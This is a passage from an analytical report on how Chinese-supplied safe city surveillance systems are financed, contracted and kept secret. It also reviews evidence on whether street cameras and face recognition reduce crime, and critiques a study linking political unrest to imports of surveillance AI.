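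The supplier may start the process itself. Huawei sent Mauritius an unsolicited bid in 2015, and the partly state-owned Mauritius Telecom later became the borrower. The buyer and the supplier sign a commercial contract before the bank signs the loan. In Nigeria, the contract came in August 2010 and the loan in December. By the time a parliament or finance ministry examines the loan, the buyer has already chosen the supplier and agreed the price.

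The loan then covers most of the contract. In both Nigeria and Zambia, it covered 85 percent, and the government had to find the rest. AidData's records show that the terms vary more than the usual phrase "soft loan" suggests.

| Country | Year of loan | Main contractor | Lender | Amount | Interest | Repayment period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2010 | ZTE | China Eximbank | $399.5m | 2.5% | 20 years |
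| Ecuador | 2012 | CEIEC | China Development Bank | $240m | 7.2% | 8 years |
| Bolivia | 2016 | CEIEC | China Eximbank | about $50m | 2% | 15 years |
| Zambia | 2016 | ZTE | China Development Bank | $178.5m | unknown | unknown |
| Mauritius | 2018 | Huawei | China Eximbank | $73.7m | 2% | 20 years |

The terms given for Ecuador are those of a $2 billion loan that AidData thinks funded the system. Cameroon's loan from the Bank of China was also expensive, at three percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard rate for lending between banks.

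The lender usually wants some protection against default. Mauritius gave a sovereign guarantee, a promise that the state will repay if the borrower does not. Ecuador's state oil company agreed to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, a Chinese state oil company, as security for the $2 billion loan. PetroChina paid the proceeds into an account at the China Development Bank. The balance had to stay at or above 130 percent of the next quarterly repayment, so the lender could expect its money whether or not the cameras worked.

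A tied loan also discourages open competition. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) argues that Ecuador's technology was chosen as part of a package of debt and infrastructure, with no open selection. A government could still hold a tender among Chinese companies. In Zambia, however, an association of African parliamentarians against corruption alleged that ZTE had won the contract without bidding, although other companies offered lower prices. AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* records that the ministry cancelled the contract in 2013 and signed a new one with ZTE in 2016.

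A low-interest loan may be worth taking even if the system it pays for is overpriced. AidData estimates that Nigeria's low interest rate and long repayment period were equivalent to a gift of about 52 percent of the loan, or $209 million, which lowers the effective cost of the $470 million contract to about $261 million. To beat that offer, a rival would have had to supply an equivalent system for less than $261 million if Nigeria financed it with ordinary borrowing. An open tender would have shown whether such a rival existed. The same method gives an estimate of only 10 percent for Ecuador's loan, so the loan terms would have offset much less of an inflated price.

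Some Chinese systems are financed by lenders other than Chinese state banks. Uganda sought $104 million of the $126.2 million for its national camera project from Standard Chartered, a British bank, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Gov’t to borrow US$104 million for cameras*. Nile Post's *Gov’t seeks to borrow 104 million dollars from Standard Chartered Bank* reports that Huawei was the designated contractor before parliament approved the loan, so a government can evidently commit itself to one supplier without a Chinese loan. Parliament approved the loan although the committee that examined it had warned that it was too expensive, according to PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019).

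Zambia has borrowed from banks in three countries to pay for cameras in Lusaka. Besides the Chinese loan, it contracted a $78.6 million loan from Citibank's UK branch in 2017. The Export-Import Bank of Korea also agreed to lend $41.5 million over 25 years, according to TXF's *Zambia eyes CCTV project after Kexim loan* (2016). Western governments that object to Chinese surveillance exports could ask their own banks about such loans.

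CSIS notes that China's own debts have forced it to cut its lending for digital projects abroad. But new deals continue. ADF Magazine reports that Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement in March 2026.

### The cost after installation

A loan pays for construction, but a camera network also needs electricity, data connections, repairs, software licences and staff every year. Nigeria built its system without securing enough money for these costs. The communications network stood idle for years because it cost so much to run, and vandals damaged it. Almost nothing of the camera system survived road accidents and removals. By the end of 2020, Nigeria had paid $181 million in principal and interest on its loan and still owed $307 million, with repayments due until 2030.

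Less dramatic failures are also common. When Uganda's parliament approved the loan in 2019, 446 of the 1,756 cameras already installed were dormant because they had not been connected. In Mauritius, the project was due for completion in June 2019, but by January 2021 only one of seven local command centres was ready, and smart cameras were working or at least installed at only 756 of 2,000 planned sites. Such delays limit surveillance temporarily, but they are a poor safeguard because a government can revive a neglected system, as Nigeria announced it would in 2018, without seeking new approval for its purpose.

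Mauritius tried to include these costs in a lease. The police agreed to pay Mauritius Telecom $13 million in advance for the cameras and command centre, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for the next 13. Ten months later they agreed to pay another $9.3 million for steel poles, because there were no suitable existing ones. If China Eximbank's loan covered the usual 85 percent of Huawei's price, that price was about $87 million, less than a fifth of what the police will pay under the two original leases. The rest presumably covers two decades of operation, interest and perhaps a profit for Mauritius Telecom, but the public can't tell how much goes to each.

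### What a confidentiality clause hides

The National Audit Office of Mauritius could not tell either, because its auditors saw only extracts of the two leases. The police refused to hand over the full documents because both contained mutual non-disclosure clauses, which forbid each party to reveal the terms without the other's consent.

A supplier may have honest reasons for wanting some secrecy, since competitors could use its prices and criminals could use a map of the cameras and their blind spots. Neither reason applies to a state auditor, who can read a contract without publishing it. The constitution of Mauritius gives the Director of Audit access to all books, records and documents relating to the public accounts. The audit office therefore questioned whether the confidentiality clauses were constitutional, and the police asked the Attorney General's office for advice.

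The deal was easier to keep secret because Mauritius Telecom had the loan and the police had the leases, so no single set of public accounts showed the whole cost. AidData notes that another well-known database of Chinese lending omitted this loan. If this can happen in Mauritius, one of Africa's strongest democracies, undisclosed contracts are probably common in countries with weaker auditors. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the IDS report found recurring problems with opaque procurement and dependence on foreign suppliers.

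Besides the price, a confidential contract may determine who owns the recordings, whether the supplier's engineers can log in from abroad, how long the system keeps data and who pays to change these settings. An auditor or data protection authority that cannot read these terms cannot check whether the police have agreed to something the law forbids.

### Dependence on the supplier

Changing supplier is expensive even when the contract allows it. CSIS warns that high replacement costs may lock in Huawei's customers. Cameras often follow common standards, but the software in the command centre usually belongs to the supplier, and one company's software cannot use another's face templates. To switch, a city has to reprocess every watchlist photograph, move its old records, retrain its operators and perhaps replace the servers.

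Peterson and Hoffman report that only Chinese companies proposed face recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and that countries across Africa, Asia and the Middle East have widely adopted these standards. A tender that requires them favors the companies that wrote them. Taking part in setting standards costs about $300,000 per engineer each year, which excludes many smaller competitors.

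This dependence also affects safeguards. If a court orders the police to delete the faces of people who were never suspects, the police may need the supplier to find every copy and confirm its deletion, and may have to pay for the work. Autonomía Digital argues that the loan for ECU-911 left Ecuador little room for independent audits of the system. If the supplier refuses access to its software, an outside expert can still test how often the cameras misidentify people, but can't easily rule out a hidden account or a second copy of the data.

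Some suppliers gain data as well as money. CSIS describes a deal in which Zimbabwe sends biometric data to the Chinese company CloudWalk, which uses it to develop its face recognition software. The IDS report recommends that governments negotiate limits on such transfers and on how long suppliers can keep data. This is easiest before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale.

### Do export controls stop these sales?

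Supplier countries could bar their companies from exporting safe city technology to governments likely to misuse it. But most export rules cover weapons, spyware or particular companies, and largely don't apply to ordinary street cameras.

The best-known US measure is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive certain US technology without a licence. By 2022 it included leading Chinese face recognition companies, many of which relied on US chips and storage. Listed companies can still sell their cameras abroad, for example to Peru or Nigeria. Peterson and Hoffman could not tell how much the listing had hurt these companies, since some may have found parts elsewhere, and thousands of unlisted Chinese surveillance companies could still buy from the US.

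US investment bans have similar limits. They restrict a company's access to American capital, and one named a subsidiary of the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime instead of SenseTime itself. Financial sanctions under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets human rights abusers, could do much more damage. In May 2022 the US government was considering them for Hikvision, but had not yet imposed sanctions of that severity on any surveillance company.

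In 2020, the State Department published detailed but non-binding guidance for US exporters on how to consider human rights before selling surveillance products. IBM called for controls on exports of face recognition the same year, which suggests that it thought the existing rules were too weak.

The European Union's dual-use regulation, revised in 2021, covers civilian products that also have military or repressive uses. It allows a member state to require an export licence for surveillance technology that is not on the EU's control list if the buyer may use it for internal repression. This provision applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems, such as phone interception tools. Some face recognition software might also qualify, but a visible camera on a pole does not.

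Israel licenses defence exports under a 2007 law, and its controls on dual-use goods draw on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. Those lists cover phone interception equipment and software for breaking into devices, but not ordinary street cameras or general video analytics. The licensing requirement is therefore much clearer for Israeli spyware than for the analytics in a safe city package.

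Closing this gap would be difficult because much of the technology has ordinary uses. The Chinese company Uniview has installed more than 4,000 security cameras at a bank's cash machines in Indonesia, and a licensing officer would struggle to tell such cameras from ones ordered by the police. The buyer can also add recognition software after delivery. A rule that covered complete police command centres, or software for searching crowds against a watchlist, would be easier to apply, but a buyer could still order the parts separately.

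A buyer's own laws can limit misuse when export controls do not. In 2017 Huawei donated 240 cameras with built-in face recognition to the French city of Valenciennes. Peterson and Hoffman report that the local authorities do not use the feature, because French law bans real-time face recognition.

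## Do safe city systems reduce crime?

Ordinary street cameras probably reduce crime nearby. Two careful studies from Latin America both found a drop of about a fifth. Neither study tested face recognition, and an evaluation of São Paulo's large face recognition system found no measurable effect on crime.

Crime is the main reason governments give for buying safe city systems. According to Brookings, countries with high crime rates are more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms, and many of their leaders hope the platforms will help with urgent problems such as violent crime.

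The answer also matters in law, because judges who review surveillance often apply a proportionality test. They ask whether the measure serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion. A government that cannot show any benefit should fail the second part of this test.

### Claimed results and police records

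Huawei claims that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its safe city systems covered. CSIS compared this with Kenyan police figures for Nairobi and Mombasa, the two cities that received the equipment in 2014. Recorded crime fell by less than 46 percent in Nairobi and rose slightly in Mombasa. By 2017, Nairobi's recorded crime was higher than before the installation.

A smaller fall and a rise cannot average out to a 46 percent fall. Huawei may have counted crime only on the streets near its cameras, but then it would need to show that the crime had not moved a few streets away.

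Claims about Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, also overstated the fall in crime. A trade news site ran the headline *Installation of Surveillance Cameras Cuts Crime 50% in Montevideo* (Security.World, 2014), but two economists who later analysed the city's police records estimated a fall of about 20 percent.

The city government of São José dos Campos, a Brazilian city with more than a thousand cameras, makes even larger claims. In a presentation marking five years of its security centre, it reported falls of 89.8 percent in vehicle robbery and 68.8 percent in vehicle theft (Prefeitura de São José dos Campos, 2026). These are official police figures and may well be accurate, but they don't show how much of the fall the centre caused.

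### Why a before-and-after figure proves little

Crime can fall after a city installs cameras for reasons unrelated to them. It may have been falling already, or falling everywhere. Cities also tend to put cameras where crime has recently been unusually high, and crime in those places often falls back toward its usual level without them.

Cities often add police when they install new cameras. São Paulo credits its camera programme, Smart Sampa, with a drop of nearly 15 percent in robberies in 2025. In the first months of that year, the city also added 500 municipal guards and 50 patrol vehicles, according to ABCD Jornal (2025). Guards can affect crime without cameras. *Sobre os efeitos das Guardas Municipais em indicadores criminais*, a study of São Paulo state from 2002 to 2019, found that creating and arming municipal guards had significant effects on crime.

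Cameras can also displace crime. In the Stockholm subway, they reduced crime by 25 percent at central stations, but most of the property crime moved outside. Recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls, because more victims may report a theft if they think footage will help the police catch the thief. This could explain some of Nairobi's increase.

Crime might have fallen without the cameras, so researchers compare the change on streets with cameras to the change on similar streets without them. If crime falls from 100 to 70 offences a month on the camera streets and from 100 to 85 on the others, the estimated effect of the cameras is a reduction of 15 offences a month, because the other 15 would probably have disappeared anyway. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups of streets would have followed the same trend without cameras. It exaggerates the benefit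 if offenders move to the comparison streets, because each displaced crime lowers the total on the camera streets and raises it on the comparison streets.

### Montevideo

Uruguay's interior ministry began installing cameras in Montevideo in 2013, and by the end of 2014 they covered 277 of the city's 10,868 street segments. More than a hundred employees at a monitoring centre watched the video and called in patrols, which arrived in about five minutes on average. Munyo and Rossi (2018), in *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, matched the date and location of each camera with 273,700 reported offences.

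Crime on streets with cameras fell by 19 percent compared with streets still waiting for one, and by 30 percent compared with all other streets in the city. Thefts and robberies in camera areas fell by 20 percent compared with districts outside Montevideo.

The comparison with streets on the waiting list is probably the fairest, because the police had chosen both groups for cameras. The two groups followed similar trends in the six months before installation, and the fall began in the first month after it. Assaults and domestic violence, which mostly happen indoors, did not fall, so a general change in policing or reporting is less likely to explain the result.

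However, the police also started continuous patrols in the five areas that received cameras. Munyo and Rossi had no data on these patrols, so they describe their estimate as the joint effect of the cameras and the extra police. The US Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the study "moderately rigorous" in *Micro Places*.

The cameras in Montevideo do not appear to have pushed crime into areas without them. Thefts and robberies fell there too, by 18 percent compared with the rest of the country. In the 2018 version of their study, Munyo and Rossi interpret this as a benefit that spread from the cameras. That seems implausible, because the cameras covered less than 3 percent of the city's street segments and would have had to reduce crime almost as much where there were none. Something else may have lowered crime across the capital, perhaps the police hiring and training of those years.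 In the published version (Munyo and Rossi 2020), they report only that there was no evidence of displacement.

### Medellín

Medellín, Colombia, had a homicide rate of 52 per 100,000 people in 2012, just before it expanded its camera network. Officials chose 587 sites at the same time, without ranking them, and installed cameras at 448 of them between May 2013 and April 2015. Permits and electricity connections largely determined which sites got cameras first, so the order had little to do with crime.

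Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, divided the study area into squares 70 metres wide. They compared squares within 120 metres of a new camera, where operators can see well, with squares more than 300 metres away. Reported crime near the cameras fell by 19 percent, with property crime down 17 percent and violent crime down 26 percent. The drop in total reported crime was largest within 60 metres of a camera, at 26 percent.

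Crime did not rise significantly between 120 and 300 metres from the cameras. The researchers add that displacement would be hard to detect if offenders had scattered over many squares.

Arrests did not change significantly across the whole monitored area, and they fell by 11 percent within 60 metres of a camera. The city kept 12 operators on each shift while the network grew, so the number of cameras per operator rose from about 32 to 69. Courts also had little time during the study to convict anyone with the new footage. A thief could see a camera but could not tell whether anyone was watching. Gómez and colleagues conclude that the cameras worked by deterring offenders rather than by putting them in prison.

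Medellín also offers a rare comparison between cameras and a less intrusive alternative, police patrols. In a later experiment, police spent an extra 50 minutes a day on high-crime streets. Gómez and colleagues estimate that $10,000 spent on such patrols prevents 0.74 crimes, while a $10,000 camera prevents 0.68 in five years. However, the camera figure includes only the crimes prevented in one 70-metre square, although a camera with a 120-metre range covers about nine. Counting them all would put cameras well ahead, at least before staff and maintenance costs.

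### How far do these results apply elsewhere?

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) considers the evidence on cameras mixed. It cites a review by the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, which covered 44 studies and found that cameras in streets and other public spaces had a small, statistically insignificant effect on crime. A city that buys cameras may therefore see a smaller fall in crime than Montevideo or Medellín did, or none.

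The cameras must also keep working. Offenders would presumably learn to ignore a network like Nigeria's, which stood idle for years.

Both cities used ordinary video that people watched. If visible cameras alone deter theft, this benefit does not justify a watchlist, a year of stored footage or a link to the national identity register, and a government would have to show what each of these adds.

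### What does a command centre add?

A command centre could reduce crime by sending patrols faster or helping detectives. Huawei claims that emergency response times in an unnamed safe city fell from 10 to 4.5 minutes, but CSIS could not verify this. Montevideo combined a well-staffed centre with cameras and extra patrols, so its results do not show what the centre contributed. In Medellín, crime fell even though operators had less time for each camera.

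An experiment in Newark, New Jersey, which Gómez and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing the centre's work. Researchers randomly assigned extra camera operators to some parts of the network and paired them with dedicated patrols. Violent crime and disorder fell significantly in those areas. The benefit came from the added operators and patrols, which buying surveillance equipment does not by itself provide.

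Some evidence suggests that centres help solve crimes. In Uruguay, prosecutors had used camera images in 288 cases by January 2016, and all 20 criminal judges in a Supreme Court survey said they relied on such footage. Instituto Millenium (2026), a Brazilian think tank, reports that Hartford, Connecticut, raised its homicide clearance rate to more than 80 percent with a real-time command centre. In Miami, violent crimes were 66 percent more likely to be solved when its centre assisted.

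The Miami figure may overstate the centre's contribution, since staff can help most in cases that already have a video or a number plate. Solving more crimes also does not necessarily mean that fewer occur. The case for command centres is therefore mainly that they help investigations, and their separate effect on crime remains unclear.

### Arrests and errors in São Paulo

Smart Sampa is a much larger test of face recognition. By September 2025 it had 40,000 cameras, half of them privately owned. Municipal guards check each alert before they send a patrol. A public counter outside the command centre, the "Prisômetro", displays the number of arrests.

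The city claimed 2,915 captured fugitives and 4,010 people caught in the act by March 2026, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). Only the fugitive captures are clearly a result of face recognition, because an operator can spot a theft or a fight on ordinary video.

São Paulo's city government publishes more detail than most. The table combines its *Relatório de Transparência*, which covers the first six months of face recognition, with its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, which covers the next six.

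| Result of the stop | Nov 2024 to May 2025 | May to Nov 2025 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 | 2,351 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Released at the station: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 | 141 |
| Released at the station: faulty record | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Released at the station: wrong person | 23 | 36 | 59 |
| All people stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 | 2,580 |

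Guards in São Paulo took 59 wrongly identified people to police stations, so the city's claim that face recognition errors led to no arrests is true only if an arrest means formal imprisonment. An 80-year-old man spent hours in custody because the system had confused him with a rapist, according to Fernández Barrio's 2026 report for the news agency AFP, *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*.

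Wrong identifications rose from 1.8 to 2.7 percent of stops, although the city had raised the similarity threshold from 90 to 92 percent, probably because the watchlist had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000. The reports cover only stops, so they do not show how many false alerts the guards rejected. They also omit skin colour for 27 of the 36 people in the later group, so outsiders cannot tell whether the errors mainly affected Black residents.

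Outdated warrants caused more than twice as many wrongful detentions as mistaken face matches did. The city blames the courts for failing to update the warrant database. But the system searches for 172,000 people at once, so old clerical errors lead to police stops much faster than they would if officers searched by hand.

The arrests also include many people who are not dangerous. Of the 2,351 arrests, 266 were for robbery and 85 for homicide. Almost half were classed as "other", and nearly all of those people owed child support, according to a report by Brazilian lawyers that Fernández Barrio cites. Collecting child support is a legitimate aim, but it is a weaker reason to scan a city of 12 million people than catching murderers.

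### Did face recognition reduce crime in São Paulo?

Arrest counts don't show whether safe city systems reduce crime, because police might have found many of the same people without the cameras. In 2025 Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes, of the Brazilian research centre CESeC, compared police stations in the city of São Paulo with stations elsewhere in the state. They found no statistically significant effect on theft, robbery or homicide, and no significant rise in arrests in the act or on warrants. The results stayed the same when they left out cities bordering São Paulo, where crime might have moved. Breno de Carvalho Monteiro describes the study in a paper in the conference proceedings *Internet* (Pinto, Guerra and colleagues, 2025).

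The result for warrant arrests is the most surprising, since the city reports capturing thousands of fugitives. Smart Sampa may have replaced other ways of finding them, or its arrests may be too small a share of the total to make a detectable difference.

The study does not rule out a modest benefit. It covers February 2024 to July 2025, but the city says face recognition began in November 2024, so more than half of the period came before it. Some comparison cities, such as São José dos Campos, had their own camera networks. Monteiro, a strong critic of the programme, gives no margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether the data rule out a 5 percent fall in crime or only a 30 percent fall.

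Face recognition helps São Paulo's police locate wanted people, but there is no good evidence yet that it reduces crime. The city could find out at little extra cost by turning on face recognition only in randomly chosen districts and comparing crime and warrant arrests there with those in districts that have only ordinary video.

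## Do governments import surveillance AI when they face unrest?

Autocracies and weak democracies appear to buy more surveillance technology from China in years of political unrest. This estimate is imprecise. It also combines the two kinds of regime, so it is only indirect evidence about hybrid democracies.

Governments rarely give unrest as a reason for buying cameras. According to Brookings, Huawei stresses crime in its marketing in Latin America and extremism in the Middle East. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) finds that African governments justify their purchases on grounds of security and development. A government that feared protesters would probably give the same reasons, so the timing of purchases may be better evidence of motive than the stated reasons. If governments want the technology only to fight ordinary crime, their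 purchases should not cluster in years of protest.

The April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, compares international sales of face recognition and related technology with the importing countries' political systems, unrest and election quality.

### How the economists found 1,636 deals

The search for AI deals began with a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. The report cited about 1,300 documents on government purchases in 75 countries. Software identified the exporter, importer, company and year in each document and recorded whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant then checked the result. Only 313 of the documents described an actual AI deal.

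The economists next searched the websites and news coverage of every company in the Carnegie report, and these 15,351 additional sources raised the total to 1,377 deals. The report was about surveillance states and might have focused on notorious companies, so they also searched for deals by 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final dataset has 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

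Because a person verified every deal, false entries should be rare. To check for real deals the software had missed, the economists read all 206 Google sources it had rejected and found two. At that rate, it would have wrongly rejected about 140 of the 15,351 sources, which is tolerable.

Unannounced deals are a bigger problem. Beraja and colleagues note that companies issue press releases even about sales to repressive governments, and reproduce one about a US company's sale to Kuwait and one about a Chinese company's sale to Saudi Arabia. Two examples do not show how many companies left their sales unannounced. The economists also excluded US exports and repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world, in case US companies are more secretive about such sales. The results barely changed. That check does not cover buyers who hide what they buy during a crisis. If many do, the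 data understate the effect of unrest.

The dataset includes private buyers because many of them are government subcontractors, and because local rules may give the state access to what they buy. Mauritius Telecom, which leased cameras to the police, is one such buyer. But the dataset's broad definition also covers deals that have little to do with street surveillance, such as a Bosch security system for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Another is an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police. The title of that deal mentions "digital intelligence" and the seizure of drug traffickers' assets, which suggests software for detectives rather than cameras.

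The economists therefore repeat most of their tests using only smart city deals, where the buyers are governments. These deals are the closest match to safe city packages, so these results matter most for judging police camera networks.

### China leads, but most deals come from elsewhere

China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215, together less than 30 percent of the total. China also made the most smart city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124. China's lead over the United States is clearer in the number of customers. It sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, while the United States sold to 57.

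These figures count deals regardless of size, and the economists know the price of only about 5 percent of them. The median known price is $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the others.

Mature democracies buy more of this technology than autocracies and weak democracies do, averaging 18.2 deals each compared with 8.5. They also buy more from the United States, averaging 2.4 deals compared with 0.8. The order reverses only for Chinese deals, which average 1.6 for mature democracies and 2.2 for the other group.

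### Does China favour less democratic buyers?

That last gap is small and could easily be due to chance, since the number of Chinese deals varies widely between countries. This fits the weak link Brookings found between democracy and adoption. But mature democracies are also richer and trade more, so it is fairer to compare economies of similar size.

Beraja and colleagues do this with a regression, a method that estimates how one thing varies with another while holding other measured things constant. They call a country a mature democracy if its Polity score is 7 or more, and put all other countries into one group. Each observation pairs an importing country with a technology, and the outcome is 1 if China exported that technology there and 0 if it did not:

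trade = β₀ + β₁ × weak + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (weak × AI) + controls + error

Here "weak" is 1 for an autocracy or weak democracy, and "AI" is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for other advanced products, such as lasers and steam turbines. The controls include the size of the importer's economy and its distance from China. The coefficient β₁ shows whether China sells the other products more often to less democratic countries, and β₂ shows how much rarer AI sales to mature democracies are than sales of the other products to them. The main coefficient of interest, β₃, measures the extra tendency to sell AI to less democratic countries.

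Suppose China sells surveillance AI to 40 percent of mature democracies and 62 percent of other countries, but sells the other products to 98 percent of both groups. Then β₃ is the 22-point gap for AI minus the zero gap for other products, or 22 percentage points.

The actual estimate is also 22 points, with a standard error of 10. A standard error measures how far chance may have moved an estimate. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors, so China's bias could be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. The result for smart city deals alone is similar, at 24 points with a standard error of 11.

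For US exports, the estimate is −1.5 points with a standard error of 7.7, so there is no sign of a bias in either direction. China's estimated bias is 32 points higher than that of the United States, with a standard error of 10, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Poverty is a more plausible explanation. The regression controls for the size of an economy but not for income per person. When Beraja and colleagues replaced regime type with 167 other national characteristics, one at a time, they found that countries with above-median national income per person were 24 points less likely to import Chinese AI, relative to other products. Poor countries are often less democratic, and Chinese suppliers are often cheaper, so part of what looks like a political bias may be a preference for low prices. A regression that included both regime type and income per person would help to separate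 the two.

Controlling for Chinese aid leaves the estimate almost unchanged, so aid does not explain the pattern. The restrictions that IBM, Microsoft and Google placed on their own sales do not explain it either. The first of these came in 2018, and US exports leaned towards mature democracies more before that year, by 23 points, than they did later. China's bias before 2018 was 17 points, with a standard error of 10. The paper reports the same Chinese figures, to three decimal places, for a separate test that uses only the Carnegie deals, so one of the two tables may contain a copying error.

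### Imports in the year of unrest

Beraja and colleagues compare each country with itself over time, because the two kinds of regime differ in too many other ways for a stable difference between them to show that unrest leads to purchases. They measure unrest using 18.4 million events from GDELT, a database of events reported in the world's news. The count includes protests, violence and fights, but also threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval, so a bitter political dispute could raise it even if nobody protests.

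Their event study, a method that tracks an outcome in the years around an event, has this form:

trade in year t = β₀ + Σ βₕ × unrest in year h + country effect + year effect + error

The sum covers the five years from t − 2 to t + 2. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as Saudi Arabia being richer than Uganda, and the year effect removes worldwide trends, such as the growth of the AI industry. The baseline is the year before the unrest.

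The table shows how much the chance of a Chinese deal changes in a year when unrest is one standard deviation higher, with standard errors in brackets. The additional controls are each country's time trend, total trade and GDP.

| Change, in percentage points | All AI deals | Smart city deals |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies and weak democracies | +7.3 (4.1) | +4.0 (2.3) |
| Same group, with further controls | +9.7 (4.8) | +5.6 (2.7) |
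| Mature democracies | −5.5 (4.9) | −4.7 (5.3) |

An increase of 7 points would be large, because the average autocracy or weak democracy made only 2.2 deals with China in 14 years. Its chance of making one in a given year was therefore at most about 16 percent.

The evidence for the increase is only moderately strong. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The basic estimates fall slightly short of this, and those with further controls just reach it. Mature democracies show no increase, and the evidence for a difference between the two groups is about as strong, at 12.8 points with a standard error of 6.4. For smart city deals alone, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

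Beraja and colleagues found no sign that imports were already changing before the unrest, and they take this to suggest that unrest causes the imports. However, they tested for an earlier trend with only one comparison, between the year before the unrest (the baseline) and the year before that.

The annual data also cannot show whether the unrest or the import came first. The paper's abstract describes imports "following" unrest, but a contract signed in March and a riot in October would be recorded under the same year. Large contracts take a long time to negotiate. In Mauritius, the police signed the leases two years after Huawei's bid. Diplomacy can also determine when an agreement is signed. According to Brookings, a Philippine agreement for 12,000 Huawei cameras was one of 29 that China and the Philippines signed during Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018.

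Unrest may instead speed up purchases that governments were already planning. This would fit the results, which put the chance of a deal in the year after unrest 2.4 percentage points below the baseline, with a standard error of 1.3. The economists treat that fall as statistically insignificant, but it is about as strong as the increase in the year of unrest, at least before they add further controls.

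Something else might also cause both the unrest and the deals. Elections, for example, can bring protests as well as promises of new cameras. Press attention could also make the two appear linked, because the economists found both partly through news reports. A country that attracts more foreign reporters in a particular year could appear to have more unrest and more deals.

Other results make a political motive more plausible. Imports of Chinese arms follow a similar pattern to imports of surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in infrastructure does not, and imports of China's other advanced products do not clearly rise. A general increase in business with China is therefore an unlikely explanation. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same four economists, describes a precedent among local governments in China. According to Kao's summary on his website, local unrest led to more purchases of face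 recognition, which reduced later unrest.

Whether governments facing unrest turn to China in particular is less clear. The coefficient for imports from the United States is 0.110, higher than the 0.073 for Chinese imports, but its standard error is 0.152. The economists report no such pattern in US exports, but with an estimate this imprecise, a large increase could have gone undetected.

### Did elections get worse in the countries that imported?

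Beraja and colleagues also ask whether election quality fell in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest. They use a dataset called NELDA, which records yes-or-no answers to questions about each election, such as whether the government harassed the opposition. From 27 of these questions they build an index, and they compare its average around 2006 with its average around 2020:

change in election quality = β₀ + β₁ × (AI imports from China in years of high unrest) + error

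Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, β₁ is −0.556, with a standard error of 0.209. The change in the index was therefore about 0.56 lower for a country with one standard deviation more of these imports, which is a large difference because the index's standard deviation within the group is about 0.6. However, the paper defines high unrest as unrest above the median in its text, but as unrest more than one standard deviation above the average in the notes to its results.

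The economists suggest that a government's effort to gain more control may lead to both the imports and worse elections. They do not claim that the technology damaged the elections. Their results for US technology support this reading, because elections also got worse when the same 46 countries imported from the United States during unrest (coefficient −0.671, standard error 0.360). One would not expect a similar decline if Chinese technology itself were responsible.

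Part of the link may also come from what the index measures. One of its four components, "peaceful elections", includes questions about riots and protests after the vote, government violence against demonstrators and deaths around the election. The test counts only imports in years of high unrest, and countries with a lot of unrest are more likely to have violent elections whatever they import. The peaceful elections component has the strongest link with imports (−0.774, standard error 0.197). The fair elections component, which covers whether the opposition could run and whether the government harassed it, shows no decline (0.091, standard error 0.340).

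A second version of the test follows each country from year to year. In this version, the measure of fair elections does decline after imports in years of unrest, but the component for election monitors, which fell clearly in the first version, does not. Because the two versions show declines in different parts of an election, it is hard to name a specific harm that accompanies the imports.

The results for smart city deals are just as inconsistent. In the comparison between 2006 and 2020, the coefficient is −0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, which is compatible with a substantial decline or a slight improvement. The economists call this result similar but smaller. In the year-by-year comparison, the link is statistically significant. Neither comparison measures the freedoms most at risk from street cameras, because the index covers elections but not ordinary protest, privacy or speech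 between elections.

### Six new democracies

The paper compares countries by how much Chinese AI they imported during unrest. Only one of the 21 countries with above-median imports became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. It looks as though surveillance AI kept autocrats in power.

However, the comparison depends on only six transitions. If these had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 19 percent of the time, according to a two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits very small samples. If one more high importer had become a democracy, the rates would have been 9.5 percent for high importers and 21.7 percent for the others.

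Even a statistically clear gap would not show that surveillance prevented democracy, because the high importers may have had stronger armies, richer rulers or weaker oppositions from the start. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and attribute the possible entrenchment to a wider set of tactics, including arms imports and the erosion of elections.

### What about hybrid democracies?

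None of these results applies to hybrid democracies alone. The results combine weak democracies where the opposition can win with autocracies such as monarchies that hold no national elections, so autocracies might account for the whole increase in imports. The economists could report the weak democracies separately, but the combined group has about 50 countries, so the estimates would be even less precise.

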